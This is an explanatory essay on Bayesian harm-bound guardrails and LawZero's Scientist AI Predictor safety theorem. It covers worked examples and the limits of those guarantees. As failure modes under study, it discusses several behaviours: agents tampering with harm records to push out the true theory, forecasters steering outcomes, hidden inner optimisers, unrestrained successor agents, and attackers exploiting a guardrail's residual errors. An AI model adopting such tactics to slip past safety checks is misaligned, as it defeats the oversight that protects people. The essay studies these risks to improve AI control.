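Suppose the observations are independent draws from one source, the theories form a finite or countable list with no duplicates, and the true theory has a positive prior probability. Then the posterior converges to the true theory, by Doob's theorem. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, selects the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound.

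For example, suppose three theories predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 90%, and the second is true. The bound changes as the posterior does:

| Posterior probabilities | Products | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.0096, 0.006, 0.009 | 1% (too low) |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.002, 0.12, 0.18 | 90% (valid but very cautious) |
| 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.0004, 0.19, 0.009 | 20% (exact) |

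Once the true theory has the highest posterior probability, a rival can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. The bound therefore holds from then on for every possible action. Convergence guarantees that this point will come, but the theorem does not specify when. As with the coins in the first section, the timing depends on how closely the rivals resemble the true theory. The program cannot use the posterior to tell whether this point has been reached, because the theory with the highest probability may be wrong.

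### Dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent and the posterior may never settle on the truth. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory gives the first observation a small probability, say 5%, and a rival theory gives it probability 1. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1, its posterior falls to 0.0055. Both theories then predict fair coin tosses, so no later toss can raise it.

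The second result relies on such falls being rare. Let w be the current posterior probability of the true theory, p*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the posterior predictive probability of z. Bayes' rule changes w to w p*(z)/m(z). Averaged over what the true theory expects to happen, the inverse of the new posterior is

$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{w\,p^*(z)} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_z m(z) \le \frac{1}{w},$$

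where the sums cover the observations that the true theory allows. The inverse posterior of the truth therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. In the first section's example, a coin has a true bias of 0.6 and the only rival is 0.5, with equal priors. The inverse posterior starts at 2. It falls to 1.83 after a head and rises to 2.25 after a tail, and 0.6 × 1.83 + 0.4 × 2.25 is again 2.

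By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare such a process to a share whose price is not expected to rise. If the price had more than a one in twenty chance of ever growing twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the share and waiting for that rise. With k = 1/δ, the inequality implies that the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example with the misleading first observation, δ is 0.05 and δ times the prior is 0.005, so the bound is almost exact.

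It follows that the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of a theory's posterior probability and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. This bound is usually too loose to be useful. With 1,024 theories of equal prior probability and δ = 0.05, the division multiplies the product by 20,480.

The stronger bound uses a set of leading theories:

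1. Rank the theories from most to least probable under the posterior.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts.

The combined probability never exceeds 1, so a theory with a posterior of at least α is always in the set. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true theory at all times and the harm bound holds for every action.

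The bound depends strongly on α. Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 5%, 40% and 90%. With α = 0.1, the set contains the first two theories and the bound is 5%. With α = 0.02, it contains all four and the bound is 90%. The posterior average is 7.6%, so with a large α this rule can be less cautious than averaging.

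The prior of the true theory is unknown, but a related rule doesn't need it. This rule keeps every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its own prior. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) applies Ville's inequality to the same ratio of prior to posterior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) shows that such sets work for general Bayesian models and dependent data, and that the guarantee still holds under variational inference. Equivalently, the rule keeps a theory if its likelihood is at least δ times the evidence. The ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, so using it instead can only add theories to the set. If the ELBO is 3 nats too low, the rule behaves as if δ were 0.0025 instead of 0.05, which makes a guardrail more cautious but not less safe.

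### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten random bits, and another list of ten bits was hidden. The reward was the number of positions where the chosen arm's list and the hidden list both had a 1, plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior was uniform over the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, which were few enough for a program to compute the posterior exactly.

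The agent chose arms at random but favoured those with a high expected reward. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was the best arm's expected average reward, about 4.1. Pulling an arm with an average reward of 2 therefore sets off an explosion 1.8% of the time, compared with 46% for an arm with an average of 4. This setup imitates cases where an AI's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

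The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each guardrail rejected an arm if it estimated that the probability of harm was above a limit C. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true theory ("cheating", for comparison) | Almost no deaths when C was small, many at C = 0.1 |
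| Posterior average over all theories | No deaths when C was small, frequent deaths when it was larger |
| Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, despite wrongly assuming independent data |
| Highest value in the set of leading theories | Few deaths and little reward when α was near 0, frequent deaths when it was near 1 |

With moderate values of α, the last guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. Higher values increased the agent's reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths eventually reduced it.

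Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at C = 0.1 because the limit applies to each step separately, and a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

For the theorem to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At the start of an episode, a set with such a small α contains all 1,024 hypotheses, including the one in which every hidden bit is 1. Under that hypothesis, an arm's average reward is the number of 1s in its list. At C = 0.1, the guardrail must therefore reject every arm with three or more 1s, which is about 95% of arms. In about 57% of episodes, it would reject all ten arms before the agent's first action.

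Learning is too slow to help much. If a hypothesis is wrong by 1 about the chosen arm's average reward, each step lowers its log posterior odds relative to the truth by half a nat on average. These must fall by about 10 nats before the hypothesis leaves the set, which takes about 20 of the 25 steps.

Larger values of α let the agent act but weaken the guarantee. The theorem ensures that the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is below zero at α = 0.001. In a separate test without guardrails or explosions, the estimates were at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

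The true theory would have a far smaller prior in a realistic model of the world. If it took 1,000 bits to describe and had a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The amount of data needed to exclude a wrong theory grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. If evidence accumulated at the same rate as for the coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.5, excluding an equally probable rival would take about 35,000 observations on average, compared with about 500 for the bandit's α. Until then, the guardrail would have to account for the rival's predictions of harm.

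### Harm and its record

A system learns about harm from records that an agent might tamper with. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so data cannot change the odds between them. If the records later become inaccurate, the data will match the second theory. For example, if the first theory is true and assigns a 99% probability to harm being recorded, but the record shows none, its odds relative to the second theory can fall a hundredfold.

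Bengio and colleagues' guardrail only requires the true theory to stay in the set, and they do not expect it to outweigh the rival theory. Both theories stay in the set until the records first fail, with a probability that approaches 1 as α goes to zero. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can therefore reject the first attempt. The protection depends on stopping that attempt, because false records could afterwards push the true theory out of the set.

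### Six open problems

Bengio and colleagues describe six problems that someone must solve before these bounds can become a practical guardrail:

1. The guardrail may be far too cautious. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and there is no limit yet on how much they would hamper the agent.
2. Computing the posterior is intractable for realistic sets of theories. They suggest training a neural network to estimate it, an approach the next section covers.
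3. The guardrail has to search for a cautious but plausible theory before each action. Finding the set of leading theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.
4. A complete theory of the world is too large to work with. People manage with partial stories about what could go wrong, and bounds based on partial theories might work similarly.
5. Someone has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. The system could keep a distribution over possible interpretations, so that it does not commit itself to a wrong one.
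6. A trained network will make errors in its estimates, and the agent might learn to find actions whose harm it underestimates.

For the first problem, they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this idea for an agent that maximises reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. Whenever its expected future value, on the same scale as a single reward, falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 999, even an agent that otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step hands over control once it assigns a probability of 0.2% to receiving −999 forever.

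The mentor also takes over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent does at least nearly as well as its best mentor. They also prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event that a short program can describe, provided L is large enough. The required L doubles with each bit of the program, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L on the order of 10³⁰ or more. Their upper bound on the number of safety interventions grows in proportion to L, so for such an event it barely constrains how often the mentor would be needed.

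The agent is also not computable, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Their theorems still require the prior to give the true environment a positive probability.

### When no theory is true

Both of Bengio and colleagues' harm bounds require the prior to give the true hypothesis nonzero probability. In one of their examples, a coin is fair, but the prior allows only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is p or 1 − p, and gives them equal weight. The log odds between the two hypotheses then follow a random walk. If p is 0.6, the surplus of heads or tails after 10,000 tosses is typically around 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one wrong hypothesis. As the tosses continue, the odds reverse infinitely often.

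With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence, which in the coin example are both of the wrong hypotheses. The harm bound then applies to these theories rather than to the world, and a theory can be close to the truth in KL divergence but badly wrong about harm.

Suppose that a machine explodes once in 10,000 uses and also produces a reading that is high or low with equal probability. Theory A predicts the readings correctly but assigns an explosion a probability of one in a billion. Theory B gives the correct probability of an explosion but assigns a high reading a probability of 53%. A's KL divergence from the truth is about 0.0011 nats per use, and B's is 0.0018. Because A's divergence is smaller, the posterior will settle on A, even though A underestimates the risk of an explosion 100,000-fold and B's error is harmless.

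*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned essay about the paper, argues that the requirement makes the guarantee circular. For a system with open-ended uses, checking that the theories include an adequate model of the world is the very safety problem that the bound was meant to solve. This objection is strong for such systems but weaker for a narrow task like the bandit, where the designer can list every possibility. The essay considers the mathematical gaps tractable in principle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) guarantees safety only relative to the Bayesian posterior, and its theorem does not cover whether that posterior reflects the real hazards.

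There are reasons to expect the truth to be missing from an agent's hypotheses. Gelb (2025) points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis more complex than itself, while the real world contains the agent and much else. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe a related difficulty in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, where two players learn about each other. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set, but the best way to learn about strategies in that set may lie outside it. At least one player then faces an opponent whose strategy is not among its hypotheses.

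Gelb gives an example in which even the nearest hypothesis never becomes adequate. A sequence of coin tosses has one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run doubling in length. The first 1,023 tosses contain 341 heads and 682 tails. A Bayesian who assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and starts with a uniform prior over it, then gives the next toss a 67% chance of being tails, but the next 1,024 tosses are all heads.

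### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the requirement by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second coin toss is a head and place no restriction on the others. The true distribution only has to belong to one of these sets.

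Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proved that if the true distribution satisfies one of a countable list of incomplete models, the forecasts converge to that model. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* then presented infra-Bayesianism as an answer to the problem of priors that exclude the truth. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the action whose worst expected result over the credal set is best.

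Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet. A predictor called Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers, expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict the Bayesian's answers and picks a question the Bayesian will get wrong if there is one. The Bayesian therefore wins only if both answers would be right, which happens a quarter of the time, and loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose will refuse the bet.

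Later theorems about this approach mostly concern regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of a benchmark. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandits in which each arm has an unknown credal set and an adversary chooses a distribution from it at every step. The benchmark is the reward the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets but not the adversary's choices. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to more general problems. One example is a household robot that can describe the motion of objects with ordinary probabilities but can only narrow people's behaviour down to a set of distributions.

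For a class of linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy's bound on total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. Their method is not computationally efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves the same growth rate in a special case, where the arms and outcomes lie in balls and linear equations connect the chosen arm to the average outcome. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so the efficient method may not extend much further.

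Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). They tested it on a bandit whose two arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes pays −1,000 instead. The agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but none over whether the world is risky, so it prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

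| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for a risky world | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for a risky world | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for a risky world | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, but its caution increased its regret in safe ones. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. Even the Bayesian that did worst assigned a 1% probability to the true kind of world, so the experiment tests only a bad prior and doesn't show how either agent would behave if its hypotheses excluded the truth.

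None of these regret bounds limits the probability of harm from a particular action. A guardrail could use credal sets by taking the highest probability of harm that each plausible hypothesis allows, which would address the problem of partial theories. The hypotheses would still have to rule out enough distributions to be useful. The set of all distributions always contains the truth, but it allows every action to cause harm with certainty, so a guardrail that kept it as a plausible hypothesis would reject every action.

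## The Scientist AI predictor and its safety theorem

A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm needs a posterior over theories of the world, which no program can compute exactly. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, plans to train a neural network to approximate this posterior. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe this network, the Scientist AI Predictor, and argue that its training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

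Developers train current language models to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues argue that both steps can give a system goals that nobody intended. The Predictor is supposed to have no goals. It receives a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05.

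### From texts to probabilities

Before training, a program rewrites every text as one of two kinds of record. Measurements, computer program outputs and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. For example, the record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards is true, even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualisation. They list what it must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

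The Predictor treats the truth of each claim as a hidden variable and estimates its probability. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.3, and a typical source makes it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If three independent sources make the claim, its posterior probability is 97.5%. If two of them copied the first, the probability is 66%. Records of who wrote what, and when, help distinguish these cases.

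The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how some facts depend on others, and it favours short programs. As with the harm bounds in the previous section, at least one program with positive prior probability must be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory.

A second trained model, the Explainer, suggests hidden statements that might help to answer a query. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. For example, suppose the Predictor directly gives a mathematical conjecture a probability of 0.60. The Explainer then proposes a proof sketch. The Predictor gives the sketch a probability of 0.8 of being sound, and gives the conjecture a probability of 0.99 if it is sound and 0.4 if it is not. The average is

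$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.87 .$$

The two answers should agree, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.87 reveals an inconsistency that training can reduce.

The last component is a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to check whether releasing an answer is safe. If H is a harmful event that the designers have described, the guardrail computes

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release the answer}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold it}),$$

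where Q is the Predictor and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log odds. It withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives them a 55% chance of working, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be 3.7.

Using log odds makes the guardrail stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. With α = 1, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a million, but release one that raised it from 30% to 50%. The guardrail also relies on the posterior average instead of the most pessimistic plausible theory, so it lacks the protection of the earlier harm bounds.

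### Amortised inference and its failures

MCMC and ordinary variational inference must be rerun for every new data set. Amortised inference trains one network to output an approximate posterior for any query, as the encoder of the variational autoencoder did for images. In scientific work, a simulator usually supplies the training examples. For the coin, a program would repeatedly draw θ from the prior, simulate 100 tosses, and train a network to turn the tosses into a distribution q, with loss −log q(θ). The average loss is lowest when q is the exact posterior, so a perfectly trained network would return Beta(61, 41) for any run with 60 heads, without Bayes' rule being programmed into it.

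This guarantee covers only the best possible network. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff et al., 2026) explains how training can get stuck before reaching it. The usual network has one part that summarises the data in a list of numbers and another that turns the summary into a distribution over the parameters. If the summary contains no information about one parameter, the second part learns to return the prior for that parameter and ignore the uninformative numbers. Changing those numbers then hardly affects the loss, so there is almost no gradient to make them informative. Training can escape this state, but only slowly.

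For the coin, a network stuck at the prior has an average loss about 1.9 nats above the minimum. In a realistic problem nobody knows the minimum, so nobody can detect the failure from the loss. Calibration tests can miss it too (see the eight-schools section). Olischläger and colleagues add a second loss that trains the summary to predict the posterior means. They tested this on one artificial and four real-world problems, and report that it closed the gap in all but one.

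The Predictor's task is harder because there is no simulator of the whole world to reveal which hidden statements are true. Bengio and colleagues instead require a training objective, J, that is zero at the exact posterior and positive everywhere else. They don't give a complete formula, but intend J to penalise inconsistencies like the one between 0.60 and 0.87. The objective must also tie the answers to the data, because consistency alone isn't enough, as the gambler example in the first section showed.

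*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier language models, which have had no such training, give consistent answers when they must infer a hidden fact from evidence. It cites earlier findings that language models break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

### Training that ignores consequences

Even a system that only makes predictions could influence the world to make them come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazil footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. If training rewarded the Predictor for forecasts that came true after release, it might learn to do something similar.

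Bengio and colleagues therefore require "consequence-invariant" training, in which the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions must not depend on the effects a Predictor's released answers would have. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' approval, as well as training ten Predictors and keeping the one whose customers were happiest. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, because training compares those forecasts with the posterior and doesn't reward particular effects. Developers may also add the observed effects of an answer to the data for a future Predictor.

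The requirement also has a mathematical version. If we reshuffle all possible futures in a way that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, a consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same answers, with the events relabelled to match. The exact posterior has this property because it depends only on the prior and past records.

In one example, a point moves one step left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects its movement. If the forecast probability of a step to the right is between ¼ and ¾, it becomes the actual probability. A Predictor with a goal could therefore steer the point to +10 by forecasting ¾ whenever the point was left of +10 and ¼ whenever it was right of +10. But the prior is symmetric between left and right, so a consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts at 5 and −5 must add up to 1. The steering rule gives ¾ at both positions, so this Predictor cannot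 follow it.

The protection is incomplete, because a Predictor that steers the point towards 0, forecasting ¾ on the left and ¼ on the right, still satisfies the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the mathematical requirement is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour. They have also not fully worked out how that requirement relates to the informal rule about training signals.

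### Theorem 5.26

The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It uses the following quantities:

- Pₙ is the exact posterior after n records.
- a_H(Q) is the extra risk from using Predictor Q behind its guardrail. It is the increase in the log odds of H, according to Pₙ, compared with never answering. If there is no increase, it is zero.
- 𝒜 is the set of dangerous Predictors, those for which a_H(Q) exceeds a limit A_safe that the designers choose.
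- ν_t is the distribution of Predictors that training might have produced by step t, since initial weights and the order of the data are random. ν₀ is the distribution before training.
- B is a loss band, the set of Predictors for which J lies in a given narrow interval.
- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, or the maximum of ν₀(𝒜 | B).
- C_bad is a finite number that limits how much training can enrich that share. For every step and band, ν_t(𝒜 | B) is at most C_bad times ν₀(𝒜 | B).

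The theorem states that at every training step,

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}} .$$

To prove it, divide the Predictors into bands:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B),$$

and the last sum is 1.

As a hypothetical example, if at every loss level at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training increases that share at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can increase the share a billionfold, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

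The proof doesn't use consequence-invariance, so the same inequality would hold for a system trained to cause harm, as long as the enrichment was finite. For such a system, though, C_bad would be enormous. How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on the separate arguments that both factors are small.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harm results only if it wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

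An appendix makes the argument more precise. Suppose a Predictor's errors can point in d independent directions, of which m matter for the harm, and all directions are equally likely. On average, a share m/d of the total squared error lies in the harmful directions. The fraction of Predictors for which this share reaches a higher value v is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{2}\left[v \ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right]\right).$$

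If 10,000 of a million directions are harmful and v = 2%, twice the average, this is about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. The full bound also has terms for the number of harmful patterns, the choice of initial weights and the effect of training, any of which could offset the rarity.

Real networks learn general patterns, so their errors on similar questions tend to occur together rather than independently. If one Predictor in a million fails to recognise gradual manipulation, that weakness could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share of dangerous Predictors would be about one in a million instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the appendix, dangerous Predictors can be far less rare if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the training loss.

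The guardrail can fail without any coordination if the network has learned nothing about how a chatbot's reply affects the user. The network then gives the same probability of harm with and without the reply, so Δ is zero and the guardrail approves every reply. An untrained network whose answers all start near 50% behaves this way. If the chatbot is harmful, nearly all Predictors at the initial loss level would therefore be dangerous, making R_shell close to 1 and the theorem's bound vacuous.

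The appendix treats starting near 50% as a cautious choice. That would be true if the guardrail limited the total probability of harm, but the paper's guardrail measures only the increase in that probability. The appendix also bounds the danger at each loss level separately, which helps if training soon moves past the dangerous levels.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Because nothing in training rewards harm, Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. But such accidents could be systematic. If the data contain few examples of slow psychological harm, most training runs may produce networks with the same blind spot.

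### Can anyone measure the two factors?

Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. This is a major difference from the certificates for language-model judges, which a developer can calculate from labelled examples.

Researchers could show that R_shell is large by sampling Predictors with nearly the same loss and finding many dangerous ones. This would refute the claim that dangerous ones are rare. Showing that fewer than one in a billion are dangerous is much harder. By the same arithmetic as for rare errors by judges, it would take about 3 billion random Predictors from that loss band, none of them dangerous. Sampling them is also hard because random networks almost never reach the low losses that matter after training. For example, the probability of guessing the right answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues suggest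 that methods from statistical physics, or samplers such as SGLD, might help explore these bands.

It is also hard to tell whether a given Predictor is dangerous, because the definition of "dangerous" uses the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. Testing for enrichment directly would require training many Predictors. If someone could train 3 million of them, test them all and find none dangerous, they would already have good evidence, without the theorem, that the risk is below one in a million.

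The table separates the claims that Bengio and colleagues prove from those they argue for or assume.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad R_shell | Proved, provided C_bad is finite |
| Confident errors become rare as training continues | Proved, provided training converges to the posterior |
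| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every loss level | Argued |
| Training does not enrich them much | Argued |
| Factual statements acquire their intended meaning | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |

The theorem needs the last assumption because small risks can add up. If 1,000 released answers each raised the log odds of harm by 0.01, together they could raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%. For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that doesn't depend on that assumption. If the Predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior's guardrail is safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't cover a Predictor whose training stops at a finite point.

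### What the safety case excludes

The safety case covers only the danger that the Predictor itself behaves as if it had a harmful goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power, human misuse of correct answers, adversarial queries, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on top of a Predictor.

The safety theorem excludes honest mistakes, which is a serious limitation for harms that a single answer could cause. In the toxin example, one wrongly released answer might be enough to cause harm, so the argument that harmful errors must be coordinated across many queries gives little assurance.

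The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, which may underestimate real hazards. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the exact posterior may give it a low probability of harm. A Predictor that copies this probability counts as safe, even if the chemical kills people. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data so that the exact posterior would lead to harm.

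### Objections and replies

Training can produce an inner optimiser, a network that pursues a goal its training objective did not specify. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network's planning would either appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could inspect it, or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. This reply depends on the same two factors as the theorem, so it is not independent evidence that those factors are small. Rarity also doesn't ensure that training will avoid such errors, since accurate Predictors are extremely rare among random networks and training still produces them. The main open question is whether networks that model human planning well tend to start planning themselves, and probably only experiments can settle it.

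A related worry, called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, is that a network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the Predictor whether a claim is true rather than what a person would say about it. They expect the two questions to acquire different meanings because the Predictor must use the truth of claims to explain why people made them. One fact, such as a drug's effect, can explain many separate reports and measurements.

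This works best when some of the data are direct measurements. If every expert shares the same mistake and no measurement contradicts it, "the drug is safe" and "experts believe that the drug is safe" explain the reports equally well, so the data can't determine which meaning the network has learned. Accurate records could not distinguish harm from a record of harm in the previous section for the same reason. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the problem is not fully solved. He argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is confident. The 2026 paper likewise says that beliefs the network cannot put into words may stay hidden.

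Another objection is that exact posteriors are intractable and data are finite. The reply is that approximation errors do not by themselves give a system goals, and that the guardrail can allow for them with a safety margin or by withholding more answers. However, choosing a margin requires knowing how large the errors are. The result on confident errors would help, but it is about averages over the queries that users make. For example, it covers the case where the Predictor assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior assigns it less than 90%. Such errors become rare if training converges, but an attacker can search for the ones that remain.

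Self-fulfilling predictions raise a different difficulty, because publishing a forecast can change whether it is correct. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 30%, but a 90% chance if it is higher, because customers withdraw their money. Either 2% or 90% would then be a correct forecast. The Predictor treats its published forecast as an action whose effects it can estimate, and separate software chooses between the two forecasts by rules that people can audit. The software would presumably choose 2%, which is sensible, but its choice still affects whether the bank fails. The safety of such choices depends on the rules, which the theorem does not cover.

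Sometimes no forecast is correct. If drivers stay at home whenever a traffic jam seems likely, the chance of a jam might be 10% after a forecast of 50% or more, and 80% after a lower one. The software then has to publish the forecast with the smallest error or publish no forecast.

### Independent criticism and evidence

As far as is known, LawZero had not published results from a trained Predictor by early December 2026. Its press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), acknowledges that the safety case rests on assumptions and says that the paper proposes experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

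Independent criticism of the theorem is also scarce, and some of it concerns earlier versions of the proposal. A comment on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the 2025 proposal, questions the distinction between predictors and agents. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move. Bengio and colleagues would place that step in the surrounding software, where people can inspect it, but the safety of a useful agent would then depend largely on a component outside the theorem. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong essay, objects that the proposal does not adequately address the consequences of success.

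*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable but treats the Predictor as only one layer of protection. For instance, if an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor could forecast the risks, while independent checks and operational controls could limit the damage from a wrong forecast. Given what the theorem leaves out, this approach is more suitable than relying on the Predictor alone.

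Building the system may also be difficult. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training for honesty requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. These are large changes, because the full objective and the method for rewriting the data are still unspecified. The design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues suggest using existing models in early experiments. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its work.
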